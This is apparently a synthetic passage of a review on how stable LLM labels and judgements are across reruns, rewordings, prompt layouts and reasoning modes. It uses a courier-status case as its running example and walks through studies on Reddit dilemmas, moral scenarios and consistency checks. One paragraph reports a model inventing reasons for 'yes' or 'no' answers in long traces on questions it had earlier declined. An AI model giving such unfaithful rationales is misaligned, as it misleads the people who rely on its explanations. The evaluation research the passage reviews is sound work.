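The size of the noise floor varies widely between models. Ayyagari had four models judge which of two answers to a prompt was better, with each model judging each pair ten times at temperature 0. On one set of 5,000 comparisons, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester can't assume that one model's noise floor applies to another, or that temperature 0 makes it negligible.

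Flips are also unevenly spread across items, which an average hides. Gemini's 4.9% came from roughly one comparison in eight, where two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Yagubyan found a similar pattern with two small OpenAI models and 29 questions. On average, about 14% of runs fell outside the majority, but the median question had only 4 to 6%, and 8 of the 29 had more than 20%. The order of the two answers varied at random between those runs, which may explain some of the instability. A whole set can therefore have a low noise floor even when labels on its few ambiguous cases are near-random.

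### Are reasoning models less stable?

The most relevant comparison is from clinical coding. Researchers in Australia took 3,000 hospital discharge summaries, 300 for each of ten diagnosis codes, half with the code and half without. Software reduced each summary to a list of standard medical terms. Eight models then labelled each summary "yes" or "no" for whether it contained the diagnosis, three times each at the providers' default temperatures. The researchers used the majority answer as the final label.

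| Model | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Same label in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 71% | 95% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Yes | 74% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 75% | 78% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | Yes | 65% | 78% |
| DeepSeek Chat | No | 70% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 72% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 64% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 68% | 88% |

Stability, which the researchers call "consistency", averaged 84% for the reasoning models and 91% for the others, equivalent to flip rates of about 11% and 6%. The reasoning models were somewhat more accurate, with 71% accuracy compared with 68%.

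DeepSeek Reasoner was more stable than DeepSeek Chat on five of the ten diagnosis codes, including sepsis and high blood pressure. Chat was more stable on the other five, but on four of those it answered "no" to almost every summary, including nearly all those where the code applied. On one of the four, "other medical care", Chat repeated itself on 99% of summaries with an accuracy of 51%, while Reasoner repeated itself on 72% with an accuracy of 85%. Much of Chat's advantage in stability therefore came from rarely detecting the diagnosis.

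Reasoner was still seriously unstable on the vaguer codes. On "long term drug therapy" it gave the same answer all three times for only 40% of summaries, when coin tosses would give 25%, and its accuracy was barely above chance. The Gemini results also favour reasoning less than the DeepSeek results do, since the reasoning version of Gemini was more stable on only two codes.

These comparisons are between models that differ in training and default settings as well as in reasoning, so they can't show that reasoning caused the gap. Showing that would require comparing the same weights with and without reasoning. Changing only the prompt comes closer, and gives mixed results. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), a prompt to reason step by step at least doubled GPT-4o's flip rate on a software classification task, but raised GPT-OSS's flip rate by only 7%.

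*A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (Smith, Ho and Laux, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Five models made four either/or judgements about each song's narrator, such as high or low self-esteem, in three rounds. For the four judgements combined, the two reasoning models had the highest kappas, at 0.61 for o3-mini and 0.59 for DeepSeek-R1, while the other three models ranged from 0.48 to 0.58. This is weak evidence because the researchers lost many of the responses, and the number of songs behind each kappa ranged from 1,454 to 55,982.

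In the lyrics data, self-esteem was the most stable judgement for every model, with kappas from 0.72 to 0.83, while kappas for "seeking recognition" ranged from 0.47 to 0.68. *Domain-Driven Design in Practice* (2026) reports a similar difference for software projects, where three runs all matched on 95% of projects for a yes/no label but on 88% for the less clear-cut question of which architecture a project used. Stability depends on both the model and the category, so a figure measured on one task is weak evidence of stability on another.

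### When a misleading detail makes a model waver

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested stability on 60 graduate economics problems. Each problem had one verified answer and came in two versions, one of which included an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. Thirty-eight models answered every version in five separate waves at temperature 0. The stability score was $(5-a)/5$, where $a$ is the number of times the answer changed across the waves.

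The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, with no detectable difference between types of model. It lowered the stability score by 0.015 among the 17 models that reason by default, but raised it by about 0.017 among the five with no reasoning mode. The models with no reasoning mode more often repeated a single wrong answer, while the reasoning models varied their answers. Varying is arguably the better failure here, because a tester who repeats the question may notice it.

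However, the effect is small. A drop of 0.015 means one extra change of answer in about every 13 sets of five waves. Only five models lacked a reasoning mode, and the comparison is again between different models. The problems were also hard rather than ambiguous, so the result might differ for a case about a courier that includes a distracting detail about her van.

### Changes that cancel out in the totals

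Overall results can stay nearly the same between runs even when many individual labels change. If 20 couriers switch from "employee" to "contractor" and another 20 switch the other way, the total number of employees stays the same. The study of software issues mentioned above also used Cochran's Q, which tests whether the share of correct labels differs between runs and would miss such a swap. In Ayyagari's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its individual verdicts between runs, yet the same models made up its top three and top five every time.

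The same issue affects how to read ReasonBENCH's breakdown of variance. Potamitis and colleagues ran 12 models on six tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnets, and tested ten prompting strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. In the comparison of models, 73% of the variance in individual item scores came from identifiable sources, mainly item difficulty and how well a given model suited a given task or item. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 0.6%, and 27% remained unexplained. For the strategies, the figures were 75%, 1.2% and 25%.

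The 0.6% covers only shifts that affect a whole run, such as a run in which the model did worse on most items. The breakdown has no separate term for a model that solves an item in one run and fails it in the next, so most of that variation ends up in the unexplained quarter. The 0.6% therefore doesn't show that rerunning a model hardly matters. For someone who cares about the label in one case, the unexplained part is more relevant.

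Potatmitis and colleagues also tried to reduce the variation, but scores from three of the prompting strategies varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. On three reasoning models, raising the reasoning effort increased the cost but did not reliably reduce the variation between runs. The benchmark tasks had fixed criteria for success, so the results don't show how extra reasoning affects labels on ambiguous cases.

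### Stable in one design, different in another

A model can give almost identical labels each time it runs one prompt, yet give different labels under another equally reasonable prompt. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of consistency. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, in three runs of each of 12 task designs. The designs used the same definitions but varied in whether the model judged the two labels together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state its confidence.

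The median kappa was 0.91 between identical runs and 0.76 between designs, even though the team compared the majority label of three runs, which removes some of the random variation. Agreement with the majority of human labellers was 0.54. In a courier test, changing the design might mean asking about a courier's employment status alone or together with her tax status, or listing six couriers in one prompt.

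The choice of design had a large effect on the estimated shares. With 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives the estimated share of offensive tweets a margin of error of ±1.5 percentage points. Adding the variation between runs widens it to ±1.6, and adding the variation between designs widens it to ±11.1. The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design.

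People's labels also depend on how the task is designed. When human labellers judged the same tweets under five versions of the task, the share of tweets given each label had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across versions. For the models, the standard deviation was about 5 points across the six designs that did not ask for confidence. This comparison is rough because the human and model versions were not identical. Reiter and colleagues did not test step-by-step reasoning, and it is an open question whether such reasoning would reduce the differences between designs.

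Changing a prompt's wording may add to the variation seen when the same prompt is rerun. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that prompt changes that preserved the meaning produced a typical variation 11 to 58 times larger than reruns did. They ran the models with fixed sampling settings, and the ratio would probably be smaller at the default temperatures that many reasoning models require.

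## Testing whether a verdict survives rewording and a changed prompt

Two managers may describe the same courier to a model in different words, or paste the same description into different prompts. Testing whether the label stays the same takes two steps that are easy to get wrong: writing versions of the case that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, and working out how many of the label changes came from the new wording.

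### Writing versions with the same facts

The courier sets her own hours, must wear the company's uniform and may not send a substitute. A fair rewording is "The company requires a uniform and forbids her to send anyone in her place, but she decides when to work." A poor one is "She works flexible hours in the company's uniform and makes every delivery herself," which leaves out who chooses the hours, whether the uniform is compulsory and whether she could send someone else. A model that changes its label after this version may be responding correctly to different facts.

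Large tests need thousands of variants, so researchers usually have a language model write them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash and did not include it among the models they tested, since a model might favour text in its own style. To keep the edits small, they told Gemini to change exactly one irrelevant detail, such as the weather, for one type of variant, and to insert one irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens for another.

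Testers can also keep the case fixed and change the prompt around it, for example by reversing the order of the labels or asking for the explanation before the label. This can't distort the facts, but it can change the question. "Employee or contractor?" and "Does the company control her work?" involve different standards, so a model could answer them differently for the courier without its judgement being unstable.

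Other variants add a statement that might count as evidence, such as "the other couriers all think of her as an employee". If the model then changes its label, the change isn't clearly an error, so these variants belong in a separate test.

### Checking that the facts stayed the same

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword factual and mathematical questions, then filtered the results. A program discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because these would hardly test anything. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each rewording asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model checked that each version implied the other. This two-way check is useful for rewording the courier case, because "she must wear the uniform" implies that she wears it, but wearing it doesn't imply that she must.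 People who checked about 1,250 pairs judged 92 to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) applies a stricter rule to prompts that ask which of two things to attend to first, such as a watercolour and a dog left out in the rain. The researchers dropped a rewording, rather than repairing it, if either of two judges rejected it on any criterion. They ignored the tested models' answers when choosing which rewordings to keep. On the 262 they kept, four models at their lowest reasoning setting showed no reliable shift. Strict filters may favour mild rewordings, though, and the paper warns that the result doesn't cover arbitrary ones.

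Human checks can also miss problems. Two reviewers audited 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's variants and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. But one reviewer saw unintended changes in 19 variants and the other in 8, and they disagreed on 25, so only one variant was flagged by both reviewers and 26 were flagged by at least one. In one published example, the model removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a dilemma about body image. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count this as a surface edit, but those facts could easily matter to such a dilemma.

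When a rewording flips the label, it is worth having a reviewer reread both versions to check whether the rewording changed a fact. The reviewer should also reread some pairs that didn't flip, without knowing which pairs flipped. Otherwise, the reviewer will find flaws only where the model changed its answer, and removing the flawed pairs will make the model look more stable than it is.

### Subtracting the labels that would have changed anyway

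*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tested reworded versions of the instructions a model had used to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. GPT-5.4 wrote three new versions, keeping every threshold and rule. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the new labels matched the original ones in 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of cases. Some of the changes may be ordinary noise rather than an effect of the wording.

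Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, give a careful method for separating the two. They tested models as judges, which pick the better of two answers. Each original prompt went to the model twice and each variant once. Let $r$ be the share of verdicts that change on a plain repeat, and $q$ the share that the variant itself changes. With two possible verdicts, a verdict that changes twice is back where it started. If the two causes are independent, the observed flip rate $F$ and the excess over the noise floor $E$ are

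$$F = q(1-r) + (1-q)r, \qquad E = F - r = q(1-2r)$$

Suppose chance changes 10 labels in 100 and a rewording changes 20. Chance will undo about 2 of those 20 changes and change about 8 of the other 80 labels, so the tester sees 26 changes. Subtracting 10 leaves an excess of 16 percentage points, which understates the true effect of 20. The excess can't overstate the effect as long as chance changes labels equally often with the new wording and the old.

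A small excess can also arise by chance. Lukassen and colleagues tested for this using the fact that a variant with no effect is just another repeat. Suppose the courier case has one repeat and four rewordings, which gives five labels to compare with the original. A program picks one of the five at random to treat as the repeat, does the same for every other case and recalculates the excess. It does this 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of rounds in which the excess is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. They also required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 5 percentage points before calling a judge biased, so that a tiny effect in a large sample would not count.

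Subtracting the noise floor can reverse a ranking. The study compared ordinary language models with typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. By raw flips, the median typed model looked more stable than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests, but in only three after the noise floor was subtracted. The typed models had looked less affected by irrelevant changes than they were because they almost never changed a verdict at random.

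### Blame verdicts on 2,939 Reddit dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the most detailed test of rewording on ambiguous cases, using 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four ordinary models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Each model judged every original dilemma three times at temperature 0.4. The models then judged 11 variants of each dilemma once, about 129,000 judgements in all. A variant's verdict counts as a flip if it differs from the most common of the three original verdicts.

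| Change to the dilemma | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Added persuasive statement | 10.8% |
| Rewritten in the first person without forum language | 21.3% |
| Rewritten in the third person | 27.3% |

The researchers conclude that the effect of surface edits stays within the noise floor, which they put at 4 to 13% depending on the model. But their floor is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all agree. The flip rate between two identical runs is about two thirds of that, or 5.5% on average instead of 8.3%. GPT-4.1's verdicts flipped 7.3% of the time after surface edits, compared with about 2.6% between identical runs. For DeepSeek V3, the rates were 8.2% and about 8.9%. Surface edits therefore seem to change some of GPT-4.1's verdicts, while DeepSeek's flips could all be noise.

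A change in point of view, which the study gives as the cause, explains only part of the 24.3% average flip rate for the two rewritten versions. The original posts are already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite kept the same point of view, yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts. It removed references to Reddit, and its prompt asked whether the narrator was "at fault" instead of "the asshole" and used different names for the labels. Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so the question itself may have changed. The third-person version, which also had new labels, flipped only 6 percentage points more. To isolate the effect of point of view, a tester would have to keep the question and labels the same for both versions.

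Persuasive statements had uneven effects. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding the narrator's claim to have done nothing wrong raised it by 1.9 points. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault, but three blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question. The new sentence is arguably evidence of his attitude, so these changes in verdict are not clear failures of stability.

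### The most fragile verdicts

Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were by far the least stable. Across the variants, 54.0% of verdicts flipped when the original was that no one was at fault, and 50.6% flipped when it was that everyone was. By comparison, 29.8% of verdicts against the narrator and 8.9% of verdicts against the other party flipped.

The ranking of verdict types is plausible, but the flip rates can't all be right. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the originals. Even if every other type had flipped at only 29.8%, the overall rate would be about 18%, not the reported 12.4%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 30.2% instead of 54.0% for no-fault verdicts. The ranking is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

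The label "partly an employee" for a courier might be similarly unstable, since a small change in the wording or prompt could move it to a clearer label on either side. In the Reddit study, 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, so most of them would have mattered to the person asking.

Repeated runs help predict which verdicts will flip when a case is reworded. The study's abstract reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between a model's entropy over identical runs and its flip rate. The body reports 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model, from a split sample of 200 dilemmas. The split-sample figures are more reliable because the researchers calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, so the same random verdict could not raise both measures. A case whose label varies between runs is therefore more likely to flip when reworded, but many cases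 whose label doesn't vary will flip too.

### Changing the layout of the prompt

The researchers also changed the layout of the prompt while keeping the dilemmas fixed. The standard layout asked for a verdict and then an explanation. Reversing that order changed 22.8% of the ordinary models' verdicts on 100 unedited dilemmas. Moving the instructions into the system message, which holds standing instructions for a whole conversation, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 had the lowest noise floor of the four models but changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

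When the models were given no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. That figure is hard to interpret because the models wrote free-form advice, which another model had to translate into a verdict. Two people checked the translations, and one agreed with 48% of them and the other with 56%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that layout matters more than anything else they changed, but some of the gap between 7.5% and 22% comes from differences in the cases they sampled. The layout test took equal numbers of cases from the four kinds of verdict, so half came from the two least stable kinds. In the full set, more than half were verdicts against the other party, the most stable kind.

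Four reasoning models then judged 1,200 original and edited dilemmas under the three structured layouts, and 19.4% of their verdicts flipped. The main text presents this as evidence that reasoning does not make verdicts more stable, but the study does not report how often these models' verdicts flip when the same prompt is rerun. An appendix has a better comparison, the share of cases that received the same verdict under all three layouts.

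| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Same verdict, reasoning | Same verdict, ordinary | How well matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 69.2% | 67.8% | Same weights |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 61.3% | 58.6% | Same base, different training |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 59.6% | Different sizes |
| o3-mini | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 58.9% | Different models |

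All four reasoning models were at least slightly more stable than their counterparts. The largest gain was for o3-mini, but it came from one of the worst-matched pairs. The only comparison that used the same weights showed a gain of 1.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance with about 1,100 cases. The reasoning models also more often failed to give usable answers. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 9.5% of the prompts that asked for the explanation first, and if those were mostly hard cases, leaving them out made it look more stable. Reasoning probably had little effect on stability either way.

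### Does re-checking cause the flips?

Three of the reasoning models provided their traces, 9,831 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each trace in which the model re-checked its reasoning, for example by reconsidering its first view or making the best case for the other side. The verdicts agreed in 37.9% of cases where the traces showed re-checking under all three layouts, compared with 76.2% of cases where none of the traces did.

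Ambiguity could cause both the re-checking and the unstable verdicts. Suppose that 80 of 100 clear cases and 30 of 100 ambiguous ones get the same verdict under every layout. Suppose also that re-checking occurs in 10 of the clear cases and 90 of the ambiguous ones, and has no effect on the verdict. Then $8 + 27 = 35$ of the 100 re-checked cases will get the same verdict under every layout, compared with $72 + 3 = 75$ of the other 100. In this example, ambiguity alone produces a gap close to the observed one.

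Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that when one model re-checked its reasoning on a dilemma, the others did too 85.2% of the time, which suggests that the dilemma prompted the re-checking. They treat re-checking as mainly a response to ambiguity. They also note that QwQ-32B cycled through alternatives with "but wait" and was the least stable of the four reasoning models, but it differs from the others in too many ways to show whether re-checking caused the instability.

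The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how common re-checking was: 45.8% of traces in the main text and 85.6% in an appendix. Only a third of the re-checking counted in the appendix was strong enough to have plausibly changed the verdict. If the higher figure is right, at most about one case in seven can have had no re-checking under any layout, so the 76.2% would be based on a small and unusual group.

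A better test would compare runs of the same model on the same case. If the courier's label varies more among runs with re-checking than among runs without it, the ambiguity of her case can't explain the difference, because it is the same in every run. But a run might include re-checking because it had already started badly. To show that re-checking causes the extra variation, an experimenter would have to choose at random which traces to add it to or remove it from.

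### Five models with reasoning on and off

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared the same model weights with reasoning off and on for five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model gave a yes/no verdict on 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode, and the majority answer was used. Gemini can't turn reasoning off completely, so its comparison is between minimal and low reasoning. Claude and Gemini each changed their majority verdict between modes on 1% of scenarios, GPT-5.5 on 6%, DeepSeek on 8% and Qwen on 9%.

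Madur's main result concerns agreement between the models rather than the stability of any one model. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with it on. On the 21 scenarios where the five models disagreed with reasoning off, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten with reasoning on. This increase (p = 0.026) is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

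The way Madur chose the 21 scenarios could account for part of the rise. Suppose four models always answer "yes" to a scenario and the fifth is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" in both modes. The scenario counts as disputed only if the fifth model answers "no" with reasoning off, in which case 6 of the 10 pairs agree. With reasoning on, the fifth model will answer "yes" half the time, so the expected number of agreeing pairs is 8. Agreement rises by two pairs on average even though reasoning has no effect. If the fifth model answers "yes" with reasoning off, the scenario joins the 79 unanimous ones, where agreement can fall but not rise.

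Agreement fell on four scenarios that had been unanimous, which split 4 to 1 with reasoning on, each with a different model dissenting. Counting all 100 scenarios avoids the selection problem, and on that count the share of model pairs that agreed rose only from about 90% to about 91.5%. A second batch with reasoning off would have shown how much the verdicts on the 21 scenarios change by chance alone.

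Madur also tested stability directly on a small scale. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Every model gave matching verdicts on 9 or 10 of them with reasoning on or off, though Claude and DeepSeek dropped from 10 to 9 when it was on. Ten other scenarios came in three versions that differed in a personal characteristic such as nationality or religion. With reasoning on, the number of scenarios with varying verdicts fell from 3 to 1 for DeepSeek and from 2 to 1 for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at 1 for Claude and Gemini. These counts are too small to show whether reasoning helps, especially since some of the characteristics, such as a criminal record, could be relevant to the verdict.

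The average amount of reasoning also varied, from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. With reasoning on, Claude wrote only a sentence or two, so its steady verdicts are weak evidence that verdicts stay stable after longer reasoning.

### Why reasoning helps more when there is a right answer

Reasoning has a clearer benefit on questions with known answers. Faghih and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. They used deterministic decoding, so most of the variation came from the wording. For each question, they checked whether the result on the original wording matched the majority result across its rewordings. Turning reasoning on improved both accuracy and stability, averaged over two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, but many results still changed with the wording.

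Reasoning can produce this gain just by making a model more accurate. If a model gets each wording of a question right 80% of the time, independently, its answers to two wordings will both be right or both be wrong in 68% of cases ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). At 90% accuracy, the figure is 82%. The courier's case has no single right answer, so the gain may not carry over to it.

Research on models as judges has a similar limitation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The models chose the better of two answers on a benchmark where one answer is the accepted choice. When the two answers swapped places, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without. When extra words padded the worse answer, it kept its verdict 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without. Jayarao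 and colleagues did not subtract the rate at which verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, and the sampling settings differed slightly between the modes, so some of the gain from reasoning may come from fewer random changes.

The benefit of reasoning may also shrink as models grow. *Multi-Crit* (2025) reports tests of models that judge text and images, including one family run with reasoning on and off using the same weights. Smaller models gained more from reasoning, while for larger ones it helped little and "may even amplify judge model biases".

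### Are newer models more stable?

A late-2026 study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that newer models are much less sensitive to wording, at least for one kind of decision. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a guaranteed amount that varied from 5 to 15. The amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure payment measures its attitude to risk. They then changed the answer format, the order of the options and whether the model saw all the amounts together.

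Across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the switching point varied less and less between runs and prompt versions, with a few exceptions among the smaller models. All these models ran with their built-in reasoning off, so reasoning mode can't explain the trend.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested four current models at their default reasoning settings, using dozens of rewordings. The switching points of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 hardly moved, while Claude Opus 5's moved by 0.4 to 1.5 tokens, depending on the type of change. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but their figures measure spread, so its larger values mean it was the least stable.

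The proposed explanation is that newer models increasingly solve the problem by arithmetic, and half of 20 is 10 however the prompt describes the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest more broadly that stability depends on whether the model can commit to one governing rule. Follow-up tests on realistic stories support this. Choices were stable when a story included a firm threshold, such as a bridge that closes if a value falls too low, even though the models then didn't maximise the average payoff. They were less stable when the story left unclear whether to maximise a quantity or hold back for some other reason. Mikaelson and colleagues call the theory tentative, and it rests on only three purpose-built stories of each kind.

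If they are right, the newer models' stability won't automatically extend to the courier's case, because no single rule governs it. Their view also suggests that a tester could try adding a convention for evenly balanced cases to the prompt. This might make the label more stable under rewording, though the convention itself could still be wrong.

Lukassen and colleagues' tests of models as judges also show progress, but not on every kind of irrelevant change. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's beyond the noise floor, but at most 6% for each of the five models from 2026. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed the newer models' verdicts about as much as the older models'. Padding the better answer with extra words made all five newer models less likely to choose it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding. *Judging the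 Judges* (2026) likewise reports that some models prefer longer answers while Claude prefers shorter ones, so a tester can't assume the direction of a bias. These results do not isolate the effect of reasoning either, because three of Lukassen and colleagues' five newer models ran with reasoning off and the other two at low effort.

The typed decision models give a probability for each verdict, which most reasoning models don't show. In most of the tests, irrelevant changes flipped 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were an emotional tone and a fake citation added to the better answer, which flipped even confident verdicts. If reasoning models behave the same way, rewording a courier's description is most likely to change her label when the label is a close call, but it could also change a confident one.

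## Testing whether judgements on related questions fit together

Rewording tests check whether an answer stays the same. A tester can also ask related questions whose answers should differ in a predictable way. If a model gives a 70% probability that the courier is an employee, it should give a 30% probability that she isn't. Such tests are useful for ambiguous cases because they don't require knowing her true status.

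### Checking a relation instead of an answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out the general method for tasks where people can't verify the answers, such as forecasting. The tester chooses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and the model passes if its answers are related in that way.

A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gives 40%, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the test can't identify which one. Fluri and colleagues mainly used relations that hold without exception, so they miss some errors, but every violation of these relations involves a real error.

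They assume that a correct answer exists, even if nobody knows it. The courier's case may not have one, so a violation there shows only that no single standard can justify both answers. Lawyers can defend different standards for employment, but anyone who applies one standard throughout will give answers that satisfy the relation.

Random variation can also cause violations, just as it changes labels between identical runs. If a model favours "employee" in 70% of runs, however the question is phrased, single answers to "Is she an employee?" and "Is she not an employee?" will contradict each other 42% of the time. The tester should therefore compare rates over many runs or subtract the noise floor.

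### Opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of factual questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Each model answered each question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair only if it met two conditions that would rarely both occur by chance: accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

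The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1.84% with its reasoning mode off, so the reasoning mode helped in this comparison, which used the same weights. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step in both modes, so the comparison is between two kinds of reasoning.

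In one flagged pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and the published trace gives the correct reason, that the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. The published trace for that question gives the reason that "south of" means little for places so far apart. Someone who read only one of these traces might find nothing wrong with it.

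Raising Claude's budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased the share of flagged pairs. Claude declined to answer 27% of questions at least once in ten runs with the smaller budget, and 6.5% with the larger one. In its longer traces, Claude invented reasons for a "yes" or "no" on some questions it had previously declined. Across all the models, trace length had almost no correlation with this failure (0.009).

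Reasoning has a larger effect on logic puzzles, but it does not always improve the answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 questions with four variants each, such as a double negation or a version whose answer should be reversed. Raising reasoning effort from "none" to "high" increased the share of questions for which GPT-5.4-mini got the original and all four variants right from 60.3% to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% because it improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on inferences about "all" and "some". It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times on the 250 questions about "all" and "some".

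Gu and Chen's measure combines consistency with accuracy. A model that answered "cannot be determined" to all five versions would be perfectly consistent but would fail if the label was "yes". Answering that way was a mistake on these puzzles, but it could be right for a courier case with a missing fact.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested items closer to the courier's case, including 100 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people who often disagreed substantially. Every item had three possible labels. The researchers asked for the probability that a label applied and, separately, the probability that it did not. For Jev, a typed decision model, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation would produce. When asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average.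 A tester who asks separately whether the courier is an employee, a contractor or an agency worker therefore can't treat the three answers as a probability distribution.

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning off. The average error was 0.293 when they read the probability from the model's first token, and 0.122 when the model wrote the probability out. The model often rejected both a statement and its negation under the first method, but leaned towards accepting both under the second. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from how the tester obtains the probability.

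### Ordered cases

If the courier is an employee, so is an otherwise identical courier whose hours the company sets. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) expresses it as a logical rule that once a case has an outcome, any case with all the same factors for that outcome and no additional factors against it must have the same outcome. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes broke a rule of this kind, becoming more likely to grant a suspect bail after they added crimes to the suspect's record.

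Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied the same idea to preferences. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement about the world, from least to most desirable. A model had to choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. Let $p_1, \dots, p_7$ be the share of choices that each version wins against one of those statements. The model passes on that comparison if

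$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_7$$

Six models ran with reasoning on and off. The table shows the share of comparisons each model passed and the share with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
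| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

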